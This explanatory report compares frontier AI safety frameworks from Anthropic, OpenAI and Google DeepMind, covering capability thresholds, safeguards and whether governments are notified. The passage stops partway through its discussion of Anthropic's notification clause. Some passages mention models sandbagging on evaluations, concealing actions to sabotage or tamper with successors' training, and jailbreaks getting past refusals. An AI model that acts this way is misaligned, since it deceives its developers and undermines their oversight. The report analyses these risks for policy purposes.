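# Responsible scaling policies and government notification: who is told when an AI model needs stronger protections

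## What safety frameworks are, and what it means to notify a government

A safety framework is a published policy in which an AI developer names the abilities that would make one of its models dangerous, and the protections it will have in place once a model has those abilities. Typical examples of such abilities are guiding a novice through making a biological weapon and automating AI research. The protections guard against misuse by customers and theft of the model, and in some frameworks against misbehaviour by the model itself. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), OpenAI calls its own the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind calls its own the Frontier Safety Framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found at least four other names in use.

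A company can carry out such a policy entirely internally, with its own staff running the tests, its executives judging the results, and its engineers adding the safeguards. Whether anyone in government learns that a model has become dangerous enough to need those safeguards depends on further promises by the company or on law.

### The if-then commitment

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, gave its general form in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024): "If an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place." The developer also commits to delaying release, or even development, if the mitigations are not ready in time, since without that commitment the rule would be little more than a statement of good intentions.

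In Karnofsky's example, a model can advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. He calls this ability a tripwire, though the more common term is now capability threshold. Once a model has this ability, the developer may offer the model to users only in settings where a determined person would reliably fail to get the advice from it. The developer must also store the model where a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to obtain its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should not release or keep the model until it can.

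Companies train models to refuse dangerous requests, but they also need to protect the model weights from theft. Users keep finding patterns of dialogue, known as jailbreaks, that get around the refusals. Even if someone solved that problem, a thief with the weights could remove the refusals by training the model a little further.

The "if" is hard to establish. Nobody can run the decisive experiment, which would be to give novices a model and see whether they could build and release a weapon. Developers mostly use quick tests that are easier than the real task, such as questions about biology and chemistry. A model that does badly on these tests is presumably some way from the threshold, but a good score doesn't show that a model has reached it. Some frameworks therefore leave a buffer, so that the "then" takes effect when tests suggest the dangerous ability is close.

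### From one policy to a dozen

The idea came out of work by the researcher Paul Christiano and ARC Evals, a group now called METR that tests models for dangerous abilities. Anthropic (2023) was the first company to publish a framework, and it credited Christiano and ARC Evals in the document. Version 1.0 took effect on 19 September 2023. A week later, in METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), ARC Evals wrote that a developer's policy should state which observed abilities would make further scaling unsafe, which protections the developer relies on, how it will catch early warning signs, and whether it is prepared to pause. ARC Evals also thought the developer should let outsiders verify that it follows the policy.

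ARC Evals hoped to win over both people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and people who thought it was too early to worry, since a developer would stop only where tests found danger. It did not think voluntary policies would be enough. A month after publishing the page, it changed the wording because some readers feared that others would think ARC Evals was offering such policies as a substitute for regulation.

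Governments took up the idea within weeks. On 27 October 2023, days before the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, leading companies published safety policies at the request of the UK's Technology Secretary, according to the UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. A companion paper, the UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, listed "responsible capability scaling" first among nine recommended processes. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks, and four more joined later.

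Twelve signatories had published safety frameworks by December 2025, the date of the latest edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024): Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, two of the remaining signatories, among six companies with no framework. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight, so the if-then form describes the leading examples better than the whole set.

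Companies can also revise their published frameworks. By November 2026, METR's *Published company policies* listed nine versions of Anthropic's policy, the latest numbered 3.4. The largest change came with version 3.0 in February 2026. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause when its protections fell behind, arguing that a company stopping alone would let less careful rivals take the lead. Any statement about what a framework promises therefore needs a version and a date.

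### From a test result to a message

When a model nears a threshold, events follow a rough order. The company tests the model and then makes a threshold determination, meaning it decides whether the model has reached the threshold or whether it can't rule this out. If either is true, the company strengthens the safeguards. Somebody outside the company may then hear about it.

Anthropic's first policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASL), modelled loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials, and placed the models of the time at ASL-2. Anthropic committed to testing for signs of the next level every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that counts better training methods as extra computation. It intended the tests to trigger early, with a roughly sixfold safety margin, so that training could continue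 during testing.

If a test suggested a model was close to the next level and the security measures for that level were ready, Anthropic would activate them and continue training. If they were not ready, it would pause training and work out whether the test was too conservative or the model really was close. If the model had already passed the level, staff would lock down the weights at once, and senior executives would meet to consider deleting them.

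In practice, developers have often been unsure whether a model has crossed a threshold. Several announced in 2025 that a new model had set off an early warning, or that they could not rule out that it had crossed a threshold, and they added safeguards as a precaution, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). For example, Anthropic applied its ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could not clearly rule out that the model had reached the relevant threshold, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). Any promise to tell a government "when a model crosses a threshold" has to cover these uncertain cases, or it will miss many of the cases that arise.

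In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to share test results promptly with its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, another of its governing bodies. It would publish results after deployment "where possible", sometimes with a delay. The policy's procedural commitments mentioned governments only as parties Anthropic would consult if an extreme emergency led it to loosen its own rules.

### Five things that pass for telling the government

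Debates about whether a company "told the government" tend to run together five different acts.

A threshold notice is a message to a government that a model has reached a threshold or needs stronger safeguards. The clearest example is Anthropic's commitment, later removed, to notify a US government entity of any model that needed more than ASL-2 security. A developer can give such a notice even if no harm has occurred and the model is not on sale.

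An incident report, by contrast, is filed after something has gone wrong. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), a 2025 law, gives large AI developers 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, as Zhang and colleagues describe. A model can cause an incident even if it is fairly weak, and can cross every threshold in its developer's framework without causing one.

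Publishing information makes it available to everyone at the same time. Developers usually do this through a system card, a document issued with a model's release that gives test results and known limitations. Officials can read it too, if they notice it and have someone who understands it.

Pre-release access gives a government body the model itself to test. A developer might, for instance, let the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government organisation that claims "priority access to top models", test an unreleased model. Such access does not guarantee notice, because government testers may spend weeks with a model without learning what the company concluded about its own threshold, or may finish before the company reaches its conclusion.

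A licence or approval goes furthest, because the company must wait for the government's consent. China's system is the closest current example. Under its Interim Measures of August 2023, providers of generative AI services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people must register their models and pass a security assessment before deployment. The assessment deals mainly with content, including adherence to "core socialist values", and hardly covers catastrophic capabilities. A threshold notice informs the government but leaves the company to decide what to do with the model.

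### Why a government might want to hear early

The simplest reason to notify a government is to give it time. Zhang and colleagues argue that notice lets regulators prepare for possible incidents before a dangerous ability is in wide use. If a model has become very good at finding flaws in software, for example, the agencies that defend public networks would want to start patching before customers can use the model to find those flaws. GovAI's *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK* proposes that developers voluntarily report capability tests to the UK's Office for Artificial Intelligence before and during deployment. The office would then suggest action to the relevant parts of government.

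Another reason to notify a government is to check the company's judgement. The developer decides whether a model has reached a threshold, but declaring that it has costs the developer money and perhaps delays its work by months. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic itself argued its old policy gave it an incentive not to declare thresholds reached, since a declaration would trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause.

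Outsiders have little information with which to judge for themselves. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate" often made it impossible to tell whether a company had kept its word. The scores measure what companies wrote, so a company's practice could be better or worse. Bengio and colleagues add that policymakers have limited access to information about how developers test and monitor their models.

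Notifying a government only partly solves this, because a company sends notice only after it decides that its model has reached the threshold, or might have. If it wrongly decides that the model is still below the threshold, it sends nothing, and officials never learn that there was a decision to question. To catch that error, a government would need the test results or its own access to the model.

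The most urgent reason to notify a government is security. A model with dangerous abilities is a hazard as soon as its weights exist, even if no one can buy access to it. Anthropic called such hazards "containment risks" in 2023. Its ASL-3 security measures aimed to keep out terrorists and criminals, but only to make theft expensive for a hostile state, not impossible. Intelligence services may know which states are trying to steal a model, but they can hardly help protect it if they do not know that it has become worth stealing.

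Publication at release does little for any of these purposes. A company normally publishes a system card on the day it releases the model to the public, which leaves no time to prepare. By then it may have used the model internally for months, with the weights on its servers throughout, and a model that never goes on sale may not get a card at all. Anthropic's newer Risk Reports, introduced with version 3.0, narrow this gap. Anthropic publishes them every three to six months, and they cover internal models that it judges to pose significant risks beyond those of its public ones, but a model could still cross a threshold the week after a report comes out.

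Attackers can read a public document as soon as defenders can, so a careful company will leave out the details that a health or defence ministry would most want. A confidential notice could include those details, but independent researchers would never see it and so could not point out its mistakes. Neither document can replace the other, because the government wants to be warned and the public wants to scrutinise the company.

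### Capability on one side, the law on the other

Most frameworks base the safeguards a model needs on its capabilities. Most legal duties instead depend on other triggers, which vary by law and include the amount of computation used in training, the release of a model, the size of the developer, and harm that has already occurred. SB 53 uses both approaches. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that describes their capability thresholds, but the 24-hour deadline for telling the state starts with a dangerous incident.

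A developer could therefore reach a threshold and do everything its framework requires without yet setting off any of those triggers. The central question is whether any government would then learn that the threshold had been crossed, who would tell it, and how long after the company knew. The answer depends on the wording of each framework and law, starting with how companies define the thresholds.

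## How companies define capability thresholds and the safeguards they call for

Each company writes its own thresholds, so the same model could cross one at OpenAI and none at Anthropic. Companies also reword them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July 2026, and three of the four updates since version 3.0 reworded a threshold. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025. In August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the highest level, but OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), posted on 1 September, still used version 2's definitions. Google DeepMind published version 3 of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025.

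### Help with biological and chemical weapons

All three companies look at uplift, meaning how much a model adds to what people could do without it. Their definitions differ in whom the model helps, what it helps them do, and what baseline it is compared against.

| Threshold | Who gets help | To do what | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | Make or obtain, and deploy, weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage | No baseline in version 3.4; online resources of 2023 in version 2.2 |
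| OpenAI, High | "Novices", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Create known biological or chemical threats | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 |
| Google DeepMind, CBRN uplift 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | Cause additional expected harm on a severe scale | No baseline year in the definition |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | A well-resourced team | Design and deploy a new weapon that could do as much harm as COVID-19 | Recruiting a world-leading specialist, with only the AI models of 2023 |
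| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody at all | Develop a highly dangerous new threat, or let the model make a biological threat by itself | The tools of 2021, under OpenAI's general test for new risks |

Anthropic and OpenAI both define their thresholds by what a model enables a novice with some scientific education to do. OpenAI's threshold is met if the model enables this person to create a known agent. Anthropic's current wording also requires deployment, so a model that is good at troubleshooting laboratory work but poor at explaining how to spread a pathogen could meet OpenAI's threshold and not Anthropic's. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, was inconsistent on this point. It used "create/obtain and deploy" in the summary table and "obtaining, producing, or deploying" in the detailed appendix, so a model that helped only with production would have met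 the appendix's definition but not the table's.

A fixed baseline year prevents each generation of models from making the next one look harmless. If companies compared each new model with whatever was freely available at the time, the new model would seem to add little, because a novice could already get most of the same help from last year's model. Anthropic gave roughly this reason for choosing 2023, and conceded that the comparison is hard to make in practice. Testers can keep chatbots from a control group, but they can't recreate the internet of 2021 or 2023. OpenAI's baseline also predates ChatGPT, so help that any 2023 chatbot could give counts towards OpenAI's thresholds but not towards Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons.

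None of the definitions contains a number. Anthropic writes of "significantly" helping a novice and OpenAI of "meaningful counterfactual assistance", so two careful evaluators could disagree about whether a model does either. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic admitted that it was unsure how to choose a specific threshold. It kept a confidential list of abilities that would lead it to add protections, and planned to share the list with government AI safety institutes and an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum. Officials who had the list would know much better than the public what Anthropic counted as crossing the threshold.

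Anthropic's higher threshold assumes a team with millions of dollars and several recent PhDs that would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred specialists in the world. A model crosses the threshold if it can take that specialist's place from design through dissemination. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level if it can help an expert develop something comparable to a new CDC Class A agent, the US health authorities' category for the most dangerous pathogens. It also reaches that level if, when connected to laboratory tools, it can complete the whole engineering or synthesis cycle of a biological threat on its own.

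Anthropic and OpenAI no longer include nuclear and radiological weapons in their main thresholds. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy covered them, but version 3.4 covers only chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI moved them to a list of areas for further research, because much of the relevant knowledge is classified and the company cannot study the risk properly outside government. Google DeepMind's threshold still covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

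### Cyberattacks and automated AI research

The companies differ most over cyberattacks. OpenAI rates a model High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It rates a model Critical if the model can find and exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's makers) of all severity levels in many hardened real-world systems without human help. A model is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. Google DeepMind has a single cyber threshold, which a model reaches if it can help with high-impact attacks enough to cause severe additional expected harm.

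Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no cyber threshold. Version 2.2 put cyber operations on a watch list and suggested that stronger safeguards might be unnecessary because defenders could use the same abilities. Anthropic still tests for cyber abilities, but a government that relied on news of threshold crossings would hear about a model's hacking skill from OpenAI, which has a cyber threshold, and might hear nothing from Anthropic about an equally skilled model.

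For automated AI research, a model reaches OpenAI's High level if its effect, relative to 2024, equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. The Critical level requires either a superhuman research agent or a generation of progress taking a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. OpenAI's example is going from its o1 model to o3 in four weeks, which implies that the step would normally take about twenty. Google DeepMind has one threshold for AI progress substantially faster than historical rates, and another for a model that can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at comparable cost.

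Anthropic counts its threshold as crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that probably include automated research. OpenAI requires a fivefold speedup, although the two companies measure progress differently.

Anthropic also has a threshold that depends as much on how people use a model as on what it can do. A model crosses it when people rely on it heavily and give it wide access to sensitive assets, and when it can act independently and conceal its actions well enough that it could plausibly commit sabotage leading to a later catastrophe. Anthropic expects this to apply first inside AI companies, where a model might tamper with the training of its successors. A company could cross this threshold without training a new model, by giving an existing one more permissions.

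### From screening to decision

Full testing is slow, so companies first screen models to decide which ones need it. Anthropic's most detailed published procedure is in version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which applied until February 2026. Anthropic ran a full assessment when a model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had fully assessed. That meant a fourfold gain in effective compute on tests in risky fields, or six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and prompting. The interval was three months in 2023, but Anthropic lengthened it after finding that teams were sacrificing the quality of tests to run them more often.

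OpenAI runs automated tests on every covered model before deployment and sets in advance the score on each test that would indicate the model may have crossed a capability threshold. It can follow up with a "deep dive", in which experts try to extract dangerous help from the model or outside scientists run laboratory studies. Its biological tests cover five stages of making a weapon: ideation, acquisition, magnification (growing the agent), formulation and release. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" on its early-warning tests to give warning before a model reaches a Critical Capability Level.

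For a full assessment under version 2.2, Anthropic first had to identify the likely routes to harm, including who might attack, how, and which step they could not manage without the model. It then tested whether the model had the skill the attackers lacked, and checked that a low score reflected the model's ability and not a badly designed test. It also forecast how much the results would improve before the next round. Anthropic aimed to finish the tests and make a decision within about a month.

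A low score might also mean that the testers failed to elicit, or bring out, an ability the model has. Attackers may jailbreak a model or steal it, so testers work with versions that rarely refuse. They also give the model tools, expert prompts and sometimes extra training, as a capable attacker would. OpenAI still regards any single result as a lower bound, since people keep finding better ways to use a model after its release. It has also considered that a model might perform badly on purpose, which is known as sandbagging. If OpenAI can't overcome this, it will assume a cautious upper estimate of the model's abilities.

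A model can therefore cross a threshold without anyone changing its weights. If someone publishes a better prompting method in June, a model that passed its tests in March may become dangerous enough to fail them.

The companies also differ over what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could make a positive case that the model was far enough below it. Version 3.4 has no such general rule. In that version, Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in much detail which tests will determine whether a model has passed a threshold, and it discusses in its Risk Reports whether it believes a model has done so. OpenAI's framework places the burden of proof on neither side. Its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, weighs all the evidence, though staff start work on safeguards once a model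 looks likely to cross a threshold.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, make the final decision and share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Since version 3.0, the board and the trust must also approve a Risk Report if Anthropic's case for going ahead rests largely on the argument that its models add little to risks other developers already create. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes further safety reviews by November 2026, one before a model moves from research to staff use and another before it goes to customers. No government official takes part in any of these decisions.

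### "Reached" and "cannot rule out"

Suppose a company's experts think there is a 20% chance that a new model has crossed a threshold. They would not conclude that it has, but they could not rule it out either. The company must then add safeguards if it has to show that the model is below the threshold, but not if it acts only on a finding that the model has crossed it.

In a footnote to version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic expected "a substantial period" in which models would not be demonstrably close to a threshold but it could not rule out the risk to its satisfaction. It applied ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 for this reason. OpenAI was in the same position in 2026. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it could not rule out that its Astra model was Critical, and 25 days later, on 1 September, it concluded that the model was.

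If a company is unsure for a time whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a commitment to tell someone when the model "reaches" it would take effect only at the end of that period, while a commitment that covers models the company "cannot rule out" would take effect at the beginning.

The date on which a model is declared to have crossed a threshold depends partly on the company. Staff decide when to test, how much effort to put into elicitation, and what score should count as a warning. They also decide when the evidence is good enough to take to the people in charge, who can ask for more. Under OpenAI's written policy, for example, its Safety Advisory Group can order a deep dive instead of making a determination. A company can delay in good faith, because more evidence usually helps. A cautious company can also declare a crossing early, and so appear to have a more dangerous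 model than a company that waits.

A deadline that runs from a company's determination doesn't limit how long the company takes to make that determination. In version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose risks of sabotage or automated research significantly beyond those it has already analysed publicly. If the determination took two months, Anthropic could publish three months after the model acquired the relevant capability and still keep its promise.

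### The safeguards attached to a threshold

In version 2.2 of Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, the ASL-2 standard is the baseline for all the company's models. Anthropic publishes a card describing each significant new model, trains the model to refuse harmful requests, checks automatically for misuse, and pays people who report universal jailbreaks, which are methods that defeat the refusals across many topics. Its security measures should stop most opportunistic attackers.

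For ASL-3, Anthropic must show that its protections withstand persistent attempts to misuse the dangerous ability. It builds them in layers, so that a request that gets past one may fail at the next. Testers acting as attackers should be highly unlikely to consistently get help that makes them much more able to cause a catastrophe than other available tools would. Anthropic must also find and fix new jailbreaks quickly. It may give trusted users a version with fewer restrictions if vetting and access controls make up for the restrictions it removes.

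The ASL-3 security standard is meant to protect the model's weights from theft by criminal gangs, terrorists, corporate spies and state hackers who attack many targets. It excludes state programmes that target Anthropic specifically, for example with a new chain of exploits or by recruiting an insider, and about ten non-state groups with the resources of a state. Anthropic left these attackers out because further testing should confirm that the model would not make them much more dangerous than they already are. It expected the standard to require 5–10% of employees to work on security or closely related tasks.

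The standard also isn't designed to stop theft by many of Anthropic's own staff. On 14 May 2025, in the month it first applied ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the standard to exclude "sophisticated" insiders, defined as people who have or can request access to systems that process model weights. Before that, it had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic argued that the weapons threat behind ASL-3 involves large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which a universal jailbreak is more likely to bring about than a theft. The argument is reasonable for that threat. But the standard was never meant to stop a foreign intelligence service with a source among these insiders, which is the kind of attacker a government is best placed to warn about.

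If the safeguards were not ready when a model needed them, version 2.2 committed Anthropic to interim measures that provided the same level of assurance. If those were impossible, Anthropic would withdraw the model and replace it with a weaker one, or delete the weights if the problem was security. It would also pause training of any equally or more capable model until the security standard was in place.

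The safeguards OpenAI requires depend on a model's capability rating and whether the model is being developed or deployed. A model rated High needs suitable security controls during development, and safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before deployment. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model rated Critical needs such safeguards during development too, even if OpenAI never intends to release it. If a model is rated High for cyber ability, OpenAI must also protect against the model's own misbehaviour when using it widely inside the company.

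OpenAI had not worked out what safeguards a Critical model would need in any of the three areas. It wrote that it would halt further development until it had specified them. It expected to update the framework before any model got that far, but Astra arrived before it had done so. OpenAI paused part of the work on Astra, continued the rest under stricter controls, and said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the framework would have to change.

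The phrase "sufficiently minimize" is open to a wide range of interpretations. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online critique of version 2, credits OpenAI with thinking more clearly about how tests and safeguards fit together and with taking seriously the risk of misaligned models inside the company. It objects that the sections on safeguards hardly mention how much assurance they must provide, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". OpenAI lists examples of safeguards and ways to test them, but describes these as illustrations, not a checklist.

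Google DeepMind sets security and deployment safeguards separately. For each Critical Capability Level, it recommends a security level based on the RAND Corporation's scale for protecting model weights, which runs from 1 to 5. It recommends level 2 for biological weapons and cyberattacks, and level 4 for the full automation of AI research. Before the general release of a model that has reached a Critical Capability Level, the developers must write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and a company governance body must accept it. Version 3 of the framework extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that reach the AI research thresholds.

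### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Before version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, crossing a capability threshold had a fixed consequence. A model that could help novices make weapons needed ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic expected that a model that could substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme would need ASL-4, including security against theft by states. Williams and Freund find that every version up to 2.2 committed Anthropic to pause if it lacked adequate protections.

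Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy replaced the single list of required safeguards with two columns, which remain in version 3.4. One lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do. The other lists what it thinks every leading developer should do, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to doing on its own.

For novel biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic's plan for itself differs widely from what it recommends for developers in general. It recommends that developers make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers could not reliably jailbreak the model or do catastrophic harm with stolen weights. This would probably require security at about RAND's level 4, which is meant to withstand most standard operations by the most capable state hackers. Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of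 topics, and to give policymakers recommendations on detecting and responding to such threats. Under the old structure, a model that reached the top weapons threshold would have triggered a new, stricter standard rather than a broader application of the existing one.

Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. The danger to society depends on what all developers do, so if a careful company stops while others continue, the careless ones determine how fast development goes, and the company that stopped can no longer do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic also found fixed lists of controls too rigid for capabilities nobody has seen yet, and now prefers to specify what a developer must be able to argue. It still uses the ASL labels for the protections on its existing models.

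One reply is that a promise to keep safeguards up matters most when competitors are careless, and Anthropic has now released itself from the promise in that case. Anthropic itself said that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, and version 2.2 of its policy already provided for it. A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to pass one, without comparable protections and so posed a serious risk to the world. In return, Anthropic would acknowledge the overall level of risk and put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate. OpenAI has kept a similar exception. It may adjust its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that a rival has released a High or Critical model without comparable ones, but it must say so publicly and stay more protective than the rival. Anthropic's old exception and OpenAI's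 current one both depend on a particular competitor's conduct, whereas Anthropic's new structure applies from the start.

When a company argues that its models are safe instead of meeting a fixed standard, outsiders also have a harder time telling whether it has done enough. Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment. It would prefer that third parties judge the arguments, ideally under national regulation, but as of version 3.4 of its policy, no third party had that power over it.

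An advantage of Anthropic's change is that it weakens the company's old incentive not to declare that a model has reached a threshold. Its declarations may therefore become more honest, although they will have fewer consequences.

Anthropic still promises to delay development or deployment in two situations involving "highly capable" models, its term for models past the automated research threshold. The first is when it has clear evidence that it is well ahead of every competitor but cannot yet make a strong argument that it has contained the risk. The second is when it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level can make such an argument and Anthropic has not matched them. It must also obtain an outside review of any Risk Report that covers such a model if it has removed information a safety researcher would need. All these duties depend on Anthropic deciding that a model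 has crossed the research threshold or, if it is well ahead of its competitors, that one is about to. It therefore matters whether anyone could tell when a model crosses the threshold.

### Dating a crossing: from ninefold to 81-fold

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy counts "double the rate of progress" as crossing a capability threshold. Its hypothetical example assumes that in a normal year, developers train with three times as much computation and better algorithms make each unit of computation three times as useful, so effective compute grows 3 × 3 = 9-fold. Doubling the rate means making two normal years of progress in one, so effective compute grows 9 × 9 = 81-fold rather than 18-fold.

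The two rates look much more alike over shorter periods. Ninefold growth in a year is about 20% a month, and 81-fold growth is about 44%. After three months, a company would have improved by a factor of 1.7 at the normal rate and 3 at double speed. If it can measure these gains only to within a factor of 1.5 in either direction, the measured gain could be anywhere from about 1.2 to 2.6 at the normal rate and from 2 to 4.5 at double speed, so a result of 2.3 would fit both. After six months the true gains would be 3 and 9, and the two ranges would no longer overlap. By then, a company at double speed would have made a full year's normal progress.

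The threshold is also very sensitive to the baseline. If algorithms normally improve twofold a year instead of threefold, a normal year brings a sixfold gain and the threshold falls to 36. If they improve fourfold, it rises to 144. A company that measured a 60-fold gain would have crossed the threshold under the twofold assumption but would be well short of it under the other two. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic estimated that the average gain between 2018 and 2024 was about 35-fold a year, the product of 4.2 from computation, 2.8 from algorithms and 3 from improvements after the main training. Two years of such progress come to 1,225-fold, which Anthropic rounded to about 1,000. Anthropic called the factor of 3 an informal estimate, and if it had chosen 2 instead, the threshold would have been around 550.

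The new rate of progress must also be double both what Anthropic would have expected and the fastest progress it has seen sustained over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI. As AI does more of the research, Anthropic has to look further back for a period to compare against.

Anthropic must also find it plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. Suppose the company reaches 81-fold because it bought enough chips to increase its computation ninefold instead of threefold, while AI systems doing research raised algorithmic progress from threefold to ninefold. The additional chips and the automation would then have contributed equally to the acceleration. Reasonable people could disagree about whether that makes it "substantially attributable" to automation, and the company's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer would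 decide.

In July 2026 Anthropic added that it would not count the threshold as crossed if AI tools greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it enough to keep the overall pace of progress steady. It reasoned that a steady trend may continue, whereas the threshold is meant to detect the start of a runaway acceleration. Anthropic acknowledged that this had "proven difficult to operationalize".

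If progress doubled in speed on 1 January, Anthropic could defend several dates for crossing the threshold. Its test covers a doubling that it "observes or expects", so a good forecast could put the date in January or even earlier. With the measurement error supposed above, the data might be conclusive in July. A company that wanted a full year's figures would wait until the following January, and would still have to establish what caused the doubling. OpenAI's test for a fivefold acceleration has the same weakness. OpenAI calls it a "lagging indicator", since the pace must hold for several months before it counts.

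OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* has since proposed that developers share capability thresholds based mainly on perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, and show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each one. A company could see the score change the same day during training, which would make it easier to date when a model passed a threshold. But perplexity measures general ability and would not show whether a model could help someone make a weapon or break into a power grid, so OpenAI would use it alongside other evaluations.

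## Anthropic's promise to notify the US government, and its removal

For sixteen months, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contained a one-sentence promise to tell the US government when a model needed more protection than the ASL-2 standard, then the baseline for all its models. In version 2.2, Anthropic wrote that it "will notify a relevant U.S. Government entity" in such cases. It removed the promise when it rewrote the policy in February 2026, and version 3.4, the latest that METR listed in November, has no equivalent.

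### Where the clause came from

The procedural commitments in Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, did not include a promise to notify the US government. Anthropic had added one by version 2.0, which took effect on 15 October 2024, and kept the same wording in version 2.2. The changelog for version 2.0 mentions "a number of changes" to the procedural commitments and gives examples, such as wider duties for the Responsible Scaling Officer, but the promise is not among them.

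The clause was third in a list of four measures on transparency and outside input. The others committed Anthropic to publishing key information about its models, consulting outside experts, and commissioning a third-party review of its compliance about once a year. Anthropic said the list was meant to advance public debate about regulation and to let others examine its actions. It did not mention giving officials time to prepare for an attack or asking them to help protect the weights. This may be why the clause lacks the details that an emergency procedure would need.

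### What the clause covered

Anthropic required ASL-3 for any model it could not certify as suitable for ASL-2, so the duty to notify would begin even while the company was still unsure whether ASL-2 was enough.

The notification requirement also wasn't tied to a list of thresholds. Version 2.2 had no cyber threshold, but Anthropic would still have had to notify the government if it decided that a model's hacking skills called for stronger safeguards. The requirement also covered models that needed better security but no new limits on their users, such as one that met Anthropic's threshold for fully automating the work of an entry-level remote researcher.

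The clause did not distinguish models that needed ASL-3 from models that needed ASL-4. When Anthropic wrote version 2.0, it was still working out which abilities would require ASL-4, so "more than ASL-2" was the only step it had defined. In March 2025 it added a threshold for substantial help to state weapons programmes, which it expected to require ASL-4, but two months later the clause's wording had not changed. A model that needed ASL-4 would still have triggered a notice, but Anthropic could have sent the same one as for a model that needed only ASL-3. If Anthropic had already notified the government about a model and later found that it needed ASL-4, it could have argued that the clause did not require a second notice.

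By early 2026 this was becoming a practical problem. On 10 February, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the entry-level researcher threshold, but added that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. An official following AI research would have wanted to know about that doubt. But the threshold required ASL-3 security, which Anthropic already had in place, so the official would not have learned of the doubt from a notice that the model needed more than ASL-2.

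### Recipient, deadline, content and sanction

Anthropic could choose which part of the US government to tell. Notifying a testing institute would have met the commitment even if an intelligence service or the health department had more use for the information, and the clause did not cover whether the recipient would pass it on. The commitment also did not extend to other governments, so Britain's AISI could have been testing the same model without hearing that Anthropic thought it needed stronger protection.

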